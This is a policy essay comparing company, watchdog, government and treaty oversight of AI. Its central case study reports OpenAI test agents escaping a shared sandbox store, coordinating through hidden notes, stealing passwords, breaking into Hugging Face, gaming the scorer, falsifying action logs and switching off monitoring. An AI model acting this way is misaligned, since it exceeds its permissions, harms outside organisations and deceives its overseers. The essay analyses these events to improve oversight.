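In a 2022 paper in *PNAS*, Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies that had tried to measure the effects of treaties, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". Treaties on trade and finance were the exception and consistently worked, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Among the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed the potential to make treaties in those fields more effective.

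States choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to know what members would have done otherwise, and an average over many treaties can hide some that worked very well. But the finding about enforcement fits the difference between trade and the other subjects. A country that breaks a trade agreement can suffer losses as soon as its partners raise tariffs in return, while one that breaks a human-rights treaty may face only criticism from other governments. The review gives some support to a plan like Trager's, which penalises countries through trade, and little to a treaty with no enforcement.

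The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known success. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) includes a similar idea, benefit-sharing, among the arrangements it recommends for AI.

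Compliance was also cheap. The American environmental agency estimated that the US would gain about $1.4 trillion from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, at a cost of about $21 billion, figures the economist Scott Barrett discusses in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). And cheating can be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen when they should have been falling. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped again.

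Nuclear safeguards are a closer match for a limit on computing power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids most members to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's inspectors check that these members have not diverted nuclear material. States declare what they hold, and the inspectors measure, seal and film it. They aim to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although alliances and the cost of a weapons programme have also discouraged others.

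Iraq and North Korea exposed different weaknesses in nuclear arms control. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s but learned the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. States then gave the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared activity. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium was inconsistent, but other governments could not make it comply. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

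The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A laboratory can use much the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and can hide the work in an ordinary building. The US lost fairly little by giving up these weapons, because its government had already concluded that they had little military use. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining. In 2001 the US rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. AI companies would probably raise the same objections to inspections of their data centres.

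| | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear safeguards | Biological Weapons Convention | A cap on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can check | Gases in the air | Nuclear material, at declared sites above all | Very little | Chips and big data centres, but not ideas or copied models |
| Cost of obeying | Low once substitutes existed | High for a state that feels threatened | Low for states that saw little military use | Very high for the US and China |
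| Penalty for cheating | Trade restrictions | UN sanctions, though members of the Security Council can block them | Almost none | Undecided, perhaps a loss of access to chips |
| Record | Almost complete phase-out | Few new nuclear states, with some serious failures | A broad norm, and one huge violation | None |

A treaty capping AI training would be easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons and harder than the phase-out of CFCs. Its most important members would also have to give up far more than under either of those agreements. Nuclear inspectors have a big advantage over anyone who tried to police AI, because plutonium can't be copied. A finished AI model fits on a few disks and is easy to copy, so a single undetected training run can supply any number of users.

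### Whether only a treaty is enough

MIRI's case rests on the belief that a system far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, wherever it was built. If that is right, a careful company or country that stops on its own only changes who builds the system. Supporters can add that only a few governments have to agree, because most leading developers are in the US and China. A state that cheated would also endanger itself, which is not usually true of an arms race. If both governments were convinced of the danger, each would want to hold back whatever the other did, much as the US had reason to cut CFCs even if other countries did not.

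The disagreement therefore depends heavily on what governments believe about the danger. If a government expects to keep control of its systems, a secret training run looks attractive. As with fines on companies, cheating is worthwhile for a state when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. A lasting military advantage would be an enormous gain, and no court could fine a great power enough to offset it.

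Opponents doubt that states will ever agree, since Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. A country that obeyed a treaty might also fall behind one that trained in secret, and trying to enforce a cap by sabotage or air strikes could start a war. Others worry about giving an international body so much control over a technology that may also produce new medicines.

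These objections are convincing against a low global cap in the next year or two. They are much weaker against narrow agreements on incident reports or testing methods, where cheating would do little to help one side or hurt the other. Even on stricter limits, the American and Chinese positions are closer than the speeches suggest. Gao, who put development first, would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. Nobody has written the definition that inspectors would need to apply either proposal.

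Treaties can take years to negotiate, while AI developers replace their best models several times a year. Diplomats spent more than six years negotiating inspections for biological weapons before the US rejected the plan. But governments can move quickly when they are frightened. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators took under two weeks to finish a nuclear test ban treaty, partly because they left out underground tests, which they couldn't agree on how to verify.

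That speed was possible because scientists had spent years working out how to detect an explosion from far away. The tools for checking AI training are less advanced, but governments can develop them without first agreeing on a cap. In July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

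## How did each overseer act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. A week later, OpenAI worked out that they were its own, then investigated itself and let outsiders examine part of the evidence. State and federal officials then asked questions and, in November, filed a lawsuit.

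### From a hacking test to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking, as AISI routinely does in its cyber tests. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet connection, and could download software only from a store inside OpenAI's network.

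Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one the models had solved. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
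|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the software store, then used it to reach the internet | A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | An alarm went off, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Crashed the store with heavy traffic | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and restarted its tests |
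| 8–10 July | Found another way online, set up a new message board and collected exposed passwords for Hugging Face accounts | Nobody stopped them |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI saw an alarm on 19 July, made the connection on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

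Two private watchdogs later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and had never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

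The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

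### What failed

Containment failed because hundreds of sandboxes all depended on the same store, so a weakness in it opened a way out of every one. The agents could leave messages there for one another and exploit it to fetch things from the internet. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the hole it had found but kept the store, and two days later the agents were online again. Much of what followed relied on flaws that JFrog, the store's maker, hadn't known about.

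OpenAI's alarms worked better than its response to them. On 27 June its staff correctly traced the suspicious activity to the ExploitGym agents and their message board, but let the test continue. On 5 July they found that someone had taken administrator control of the store, but the leaders in charge of incidents did not realise that agents were cooperating. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of written reasoning on agents that wrote code for its staff, and did less of it in research tests like this one.

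OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI's researchers improved the detection methods after they knew what to look for, and an earlier alarm would have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

Hugging Face had weaknesses too. The agents uploaded a dataset that made its servers leak passwords, which gave access to far more than those servers. Some users had also left account passwords publicly visible. Still, Hugging Face detected and ended the attack without OpenAI's help.

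Hugging Face may also have been lucky, because most of the attacking agents had stopped by the time it shut them out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of them stopped at once, including all of the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the agents, since so many are unlikely to have run out of budget at the same moment.

### Why the agents did it

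The agents had instructions to use only one specified flaw, and their messages and written reasoning show they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began joined in anyway.

The agents also didn't need to break into Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the main board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit calculated flags because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got each flag. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the calculated flags could have earned them full marks.

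We can only infer what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This seems more likely, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune (2026), thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

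OpenAI reviewed the models' training and found that cheating had become more common as it went on, partly because training sometimes rewarded it. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. This is a convincing explanation of the models' behavior, but it comes from OpenAI alone, because the outside investigators had agreed not to examine training.

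OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents at the same time. That combination may well have been rare, but each condition had been present for weeks, and agents had been leaving each other notes and reaching the internet since May.

### How OpenAI investigated itself

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym within a day of the alarm on 19 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. On 26 August, five weeks after it told the public about the attack, it published a 37-page technical report concluding that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop.

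The report contains damaging facts that outsiders could hardly have found, especially the alarms of 27 June and 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those alarms. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought it safe to let the test continue, or why it restarted testing on 7 July. It says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

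Besides pausing some training in August, OpenAI made changes to each part of its safety work:

- It removed the software store from its research sandboxes, put risky agents in stronger ones and added separate controls on their network access.
- It began extending its monitoring of written reasoning to every model that can use tools.
- It is training models to respect the limits of a task and to resist improper requests from other agents.
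- Staff who receive a serious alarm must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The rule about alarms deals most directly with what went wrong. On 27 June the staff had established that the alarm was real, so under this rule they would have had to stop the test. But somebody still has to be willing to halt work that colleagues are waiting for. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alarm.

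OpenAI also reports that when it repeated the test with the instructions and software it provides to customers, models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. This is reassuring for customers but less relevant to the break-in, which happened in research, where those protections were missing.

### What the watchdogs could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators arrived on 29 July, 16 days after Hugging Face ended the attack. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back.

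The investigators began with about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 records, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited the investigation in several ways. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, which did not cover the models' training, the quality of the safeguards, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators couldn't run the main research model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing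 important to their conclusions, apart from what they mark in the text.

The investigators write that if their report were too harsh, other companies might never invite outsiders in after an accident, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. Even if those conclusions are right, an investigator who needs an invitation isn't fully independent.

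The amount of evidence also limited the investigation. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen passwords to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

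Wijk and colleagues still learned things that OpenAI's report lacks or explains differently, including the likely motive and the number of agents involved. They also found that about 7% of the agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions. These were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The falsification is still a concern for anyone who relies on such records to monitor agents.

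The investigators couldn't judge the decision to keep the test running on 27 June because their questions didn't cover it, although it fell within the dates they examined. On 28 July, the day before they arrived, METR called for broader investigations that would also trace such behaviour to its causes in training and check whether the planned fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The agreements OpenAI signed with outside evaluators in November give some of them a view of training, but only from then on.

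### What American officials did

Fifteen state attorneys general jointly demanded more openness from OpenAI in August (City & State PA, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* mistakenly says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which escaped from a test and was never on sale.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in in September. That month, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

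California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, after serving it with a subpoena in September (according to the Los Angeles Times) or October (according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The suit makes two main claims, and no court has yet ruled on either.

The first claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs of escape. If he wins on this point, companies'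 public assurances about safety will carry more legal risk.

The state's second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This may be the harder claim to prove, because the break-in mainly affected one company, so the state has to rely on the risk to everyone else.

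Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 cases counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court might instead count violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled, and reach a far larger sum. Even so, an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

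OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists steps the company had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Bonta's office maintains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

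Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state doesn't need to show that OpenAI could have predicted the exact route, even if the company answers that the agents used previously unknown flaws. Agents had been using the same store to reach the internet since 26 May, and OpenAI had found them in control of it on 5 July. Pusateri's point about other companies is a fair complaint about who gets sued, but a common practice can still be careless.

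The suit might also lead other companies to investigate less thoroughly or keep fewer records, because much of the public evidence against OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself. That evidence includes the count of more than 80 cases and the company's later finding that some of its agents had switched off monitoring. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem by penalizing companies that stay silent, but California's SB 53 may not cover a break-in that injures nobody.

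### Other countries and other companies

No international body took part in these investigations. The European Commission came closest when it asked OpenAI in the autumn about incidents that affected the EU. The US-China incident channel did not exist in July, and would not have helped a private company such as Hugging Face find its attacker.

In another case, which did cross a border, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report on that attack doesn't mention this access.

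Anthropic took longer to disclose its best-known incidents than OpenAI took to disclose the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced that attack ten days after the break-in. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency, the Turkish news service. The tests dated back to April, so the delay may have been more than three months. The publicity around OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic's disclosure.

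Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents, which supports Pusateri's claim that the problem is general. Even the British government's testers at AISI have had models act against outside targets. The delay was short in OpenAI's case largely because Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

### How far one case can be trusted

A single incident, like a single failed test, can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. This incident showed that a leading developer can see an alarm, identify the cause and leave the agents running. It also showed that a victim can detect an attack six days before the developer notices anything wrong, and that three outsiders with good access can correct part of a company's account within a month. The known cases aren't a random sample, because they include only those that somebody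 noticed.

The case also gives no basis for ranking the four kinds of oversight. They didn't work separately, since METR and Redwood relied on OpenAI's records and California relies heavily on what OpenAI has admitted. Only OpenAI was in a position to stop the attack before it started. The watchdogs and officials got involved afterwards, so their work can't show whether an outsider who had seen the alarm on 27 June would have stopped the test. No treaty was in place to help, so the case can't show how well one would have worked.

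OpenAI announced its part in the attack one day after discovering it. That was fast, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's honesty. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, had told law enforcement and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI's systems, so keeping quiet would have been risky. A break-in that the victim never noticed would be a better test of whether a company reports its own accidents.

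## How do the four options compare, and how can they be combined?

Companies, private watchdogs, governments and treaties each bring different strengths to the job. Seven qualities matter in comparing them:

- Technical expertise is the ability to judge whether a test or safeguard is any good.
- Access to information means being able to see unreleased models and internal records, and to question staff.
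- An overseer has independence if it loses nothing by reporting bad news.
- Speed covers how soon it can notice a problem, act on it and update its rules.
- Power to enforce is the ability to make a company stop, repair something or pay.
- Reach is the range of developers and countries it covers.
- An overseer has public legitimacy if the people who bear the risk accept its right to decide.

| | Companies | Private watchdogs | Governments | Treaties |
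|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | High, because they build the systems | High in narrow specialities, but few people | Good in a few institutes, thin elsewhere | Low, and mostly borrowed from member states |
| Access to information | Complete, if anyone looks | Whatever companies agree to show | Strong on paper in the EU, weaker in the US | Weak, because states guard their secrets |
| Independence | Low, since the same managers answer for sales | Moderate, since most need an invitation | Moderate, since they also want their own industry to win | Moderate, since powerful members can block action |
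| Speed | Minutes to days | Weeks to months | Years for a law, days for an emergency order | Usually years |
| Power to enforce | Total over their own models, none over rivals' | Only publicity | Fines, orders and bans, where a law allows them | Trade penalties, if members agree to them |
| Reach | One company | Companies that cooperate, and open-weight models | Every company that serves the country | Possibly worldwide, but only states that join |
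| Public legitimacy | Low when they act alone | High for independent experts | Many people want them in charge, but few trust them | Mixed, and weak in the US and China |

Governments may have less expertise than the table suggests. CAISI's budget is only $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way. FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers, has $1.3 billion, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. But governments can choose to spend more, and Britain's AISI built Zero Energy, so a government can acquire the expertise. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale.

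Governments can also act faster than many people expect. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), fear of cyberattacks led the Trump administration to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June, the administration effectively suspended Fable 5 with an export-control order, a tool for restricting foreign sales. Third Way calls this approach to governing releases opaque and ad hoc, so acting quickly also made regulation less predictable.

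It is harder to say how much national law can control. Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argues that a state can regulate how people use AI but can't decide alone what AI is able to do, because dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions develop it. This probably overstates the problem for the most advanced AI, which only a few companies can afford to develop. The argument becomes more accurate some months later, when open-weight models catch up.

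### Which overseer suits which task

The main thing testing lacks is independence. Companies have the expertise and access to test their own systems, and outsiders can check the results later by repeating the tests. Private evaluators are well placed to do this if a government guarantees their access and someone other than the company pays them.

Monitoring depends more on access and speed. Only the company can watch millions of conversations as they happen, and few users would want a government or a charity to read them. Outsiders can still check how well the monitoring works by planting known bad cases, and governments can require companies to report what they find.

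Robustness needs attackers who really want to succeed and a developer who repairs the weaknesses they find. Bug bounties, private red teams and public institutes can all supply attackers, and using several helps because they notice different weaknesses. Nobody can repair open-weight models once people have downloaded them, so the decision to release them matters most, and only a government can overrule the developer on that decision.

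The kind of harm also affects who should take the lead. Where accidents would mainly hurt strangers rather than customers, companies need outside pressure, such as liability. Companies and the police have to share information about misuse, because companies can see user accounts and ban criminals, but only the police can arrest them. No single company can solve structural risks, because they come from competition between companies. A government can bind all the competitors in its market, and a treaty could do the same for competing governments.

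A remedy for one harm can make another worse. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that spreading AI development more widely may make rules harder to enforce, and that restricting a model's offensive abilities may weaken useful ones. A government that allowed only three companies to build frontier models could watch those companies closely for misuse, but it would also give them a great deal of power.

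### Responsive regulation

*Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes one way of combining overseers. A regulator starts with persuasion and becomes tougher only if a company doesn't cooperate. The possible responses form a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, where an official explains the rule and asks the company to follow it. The levels above are a warning letter, a fine, prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. When the company cooperates again, the regulator moves back down.

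Braithwaite studied inspections of nursing homes and coal mines. He found that many managers made expensive repairs simply because the law required them, even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. Punishing everybody would insult these managers. But others took advantage of any inspector who relied on goodwill, so using only persuasion would reward cheats. Friendly inspectors also learned more, because nursing home staff gave them a useful tip on almost every visit. AI evaluators also rely on tips from staff.

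*Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) explains that persuasion works only if the regulator can impose severe penalties and is willing to use them. The regulator also needs smaller penalties that it would use more readily. Suppose skipping a test saves a company $5 million, and the regulator's only penalty is a week-long sales ban that would cost the company $200 million. If the company sees a 1% chance of a ban over one missing test, its expected loss is $2 million, so it still gains by skipping the test. A $10 million fine that the regulator would impose 80% of the time has an expected cost of $8 million, so it deters the company better than the ban.

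In *Responsive regulation*, a summary of the theory on his website, Braithwaite also argues that regulators need third parties to watch them, because otherwise money will capture and corrupt them. In AI, this could mean giving an outside evaluator the right to see the evidence and to complain if the regulator does nothing.

Gradual escalation works poorly when the harm can't be undone. A regulator can safely start with a friendly call about a late report, but not about a model that may help someone make a virus. Persuasion is also weaker when a company expects to deal with the regulator only once, or thinks its next model will decide who wins the AI race.

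### Regulating self-regulation

Meta-regulation, the other main approach, is the "regulation of self-regulation". *Regulatory Abdication in Practice* (Coglianese, 2020) describes it as a deliberate effort to get private firms to create their own internal rules. The state then oversees how well those rules work. California's SB 53 is a mild version, because it holds large developers to safety frameworks they write themselves.

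The approach suits fast-changing technology because officials don't have to prescribe every test, but they still have to recognise a bad framework. Singer and colleagues, who support SB 53, say that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Fiona Simon's book used Australian electricity regulation to criticise meta-regulation. In his review, Coglianese replied that the regulators in her case were "passive, defensive, and weak", and so had abandoned their job rather than tried meta-regulation. That may be fair, but if supporters explain every failure by saying the regulators abandoned their job, no evidence can count against the theory. It is more useful to check whether officials have ever rejected a company's plan or made the company change one.

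In American finance, the balance between private rules and public supervision has shifted towards the government. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, while the government kept the power to intervene. After gaps appeared in this system, in 1975 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission much more control over the exchanges' rules and discipline. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, expects government control over an AI version of FINRA to grow in the same way, because a private body that could keep a company's model off the market would need close government supervision to satisfy the American constitution. That supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

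Frazier would therefore divide the work by how coercive it is. Private bodies would develop standards, test models and audit companies. A federal agency would make, or promptly review, any decision to compel disclosure, punish a company or stop a release. This division is sensible, but he would also have separate private bodies for dangers such as hacking and biology, which seems awkward when the same model can pose both dangers. Its developer would have to satisfy several bodies, and none of them would be responsible for the whole model.

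### A missed testing deadline

Suppose a company's published framework promises to finish testing a new model's biological abilities, and show the results to an outside evaluator, before a set date and before any release. The company misses the date. Suppose also that the regulator has all the powers in the pyramid.

| Day | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The deadline passes with the test half finished | The company's safety officer postpones the release and tells the evaluator and the regulator why |
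| 21 | The company misses its new date and announces a release anyway | The evaluator publicly reports that it has not seen a finished test |
| 22 | The company keeps its plan | The regulator calls, then sends a warning with a 14-day limit |
| 36 | The company releases the model | The regulator fines it, demands its records and begins its own test |
| 43 | The test is still unfinished | The regulator suspends sales and alerts its foreign counterparts, which can decide whether to do the same |
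| 60 | The company finishes the test and the model passes | The regulator lifts the suspension, but the fine stands |

Most cases should end on day 0. A company that reports its own delay should get milder treatment than one that hides it, or the company will hide its next delay. But if the half-finished test suggests that the model could help someone make a weapon, the regulator should forbid the release immediately.

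In December 2026 few authorities could carry out this whole sequence. California could impose the fine but not the suspension. The EU could do both, but only for its own market. No AI treaty would oblige a foreign regulator to respond. Under Thomas's proposal, an industry body that every frontier company would have to join would act first. It could fine the company and suspend the model, and if it did nothing, a federal agency could go to court.

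### Whom people trust to oversee AI

Americans' answers about who should oversee AI depend heavily on the choices a pollster offers. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49% of 1,690 adults said the government should have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety, while 15% chose the companies. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when a December 2025 poll asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The tech industry came first only because the poll split government into three options, which together drew 61%.

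People can want the government to oversee AI without expecting it to do so well. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Trust seems to depend partly on which party is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as Trump replaced Biden, distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. A regulator with some independence from the White House might better keep its legitimacy when the presidency changes parties.

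Independent experts do best in opinion polls. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, a group that promotes new ways of governing AI, 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for tech companies and 35% for the federal government (*Insights Report 2025*). Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release. In Verasight's poll, 89% wanted companies to submit their most powerful models to independent review.

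Views on international oversight are less settled. In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. "None of the above" was the most common answer, followed by multinational and public-private partnerships. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* treats this as evidence about oversight, although respondents were asked about running AI systems rather than checking systems run by others.

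*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals differed in their aim, in who would govern and in whether they were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that did the opposite. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. In the two countries that a treaty needs most, people did not favor international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

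Surveys of specialists cover what companies should do more than who should make them do it. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), and 98% agreed that leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities and accept outside audits. Axios reports that by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured government over companies more strongly than others did, but few of them are likely to be AI experts.

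### How combinations fail

Companies may comply only on paper. The company in the example could have met its deadline by running a shorter test on an easier set of questions, and its file would have looked complete. A regulator that reads only the file would reward this. It would do better to repeat some of the tests, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution measurements, than to ask for a longer report.

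Standards can also leave out some harms. Google has proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI, under a federal agency, that would concentrate on serious threats to national security and public safety. *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, in Tech Policy Press, objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A company could follow all of this regulator's rules and still cause harm that they don't cover.

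Overlapping duties waste effort when they require the same information in different forms. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the European Commission counts a serious cybersecurity breach related to a frontier model as a serious incident. California counts the theft of a model only if it leads to death or injury. A company whose model is stolen might therefore need lawyers in two places to work out whom to tell. A common reporting form would solve much of this. Thomas criticises regulatory markets for a different kind of overlap, because the government would have to repeat the private auditors' tests to know whether they were valid. But some repetition is worthwhile, since it keeps auditors honest.

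Combinations can also fail because each overseer relies on the others. Suppose one inspector working alone would find 80% of serious faults, but when a second is added, both become less careful and each finds only 50%. If their misses are independent, together they find 75% (1 − 0.5²), less than the first would have found alone. If both read the same company summary, they may miss the same faults and together find only 50%. Regulators can reduce this risk by naming who must examine the original records.

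A favourable audit could have the same effect on the government. The Cato Institute asks whether, under the White House Accord, a company that received one would be safe from legal action by the authorities. The Accord doesn't specify this. If so, a weak audit that missed a problem would also prevent the government from taking the company to court over it.

### The case for one dominant overseer

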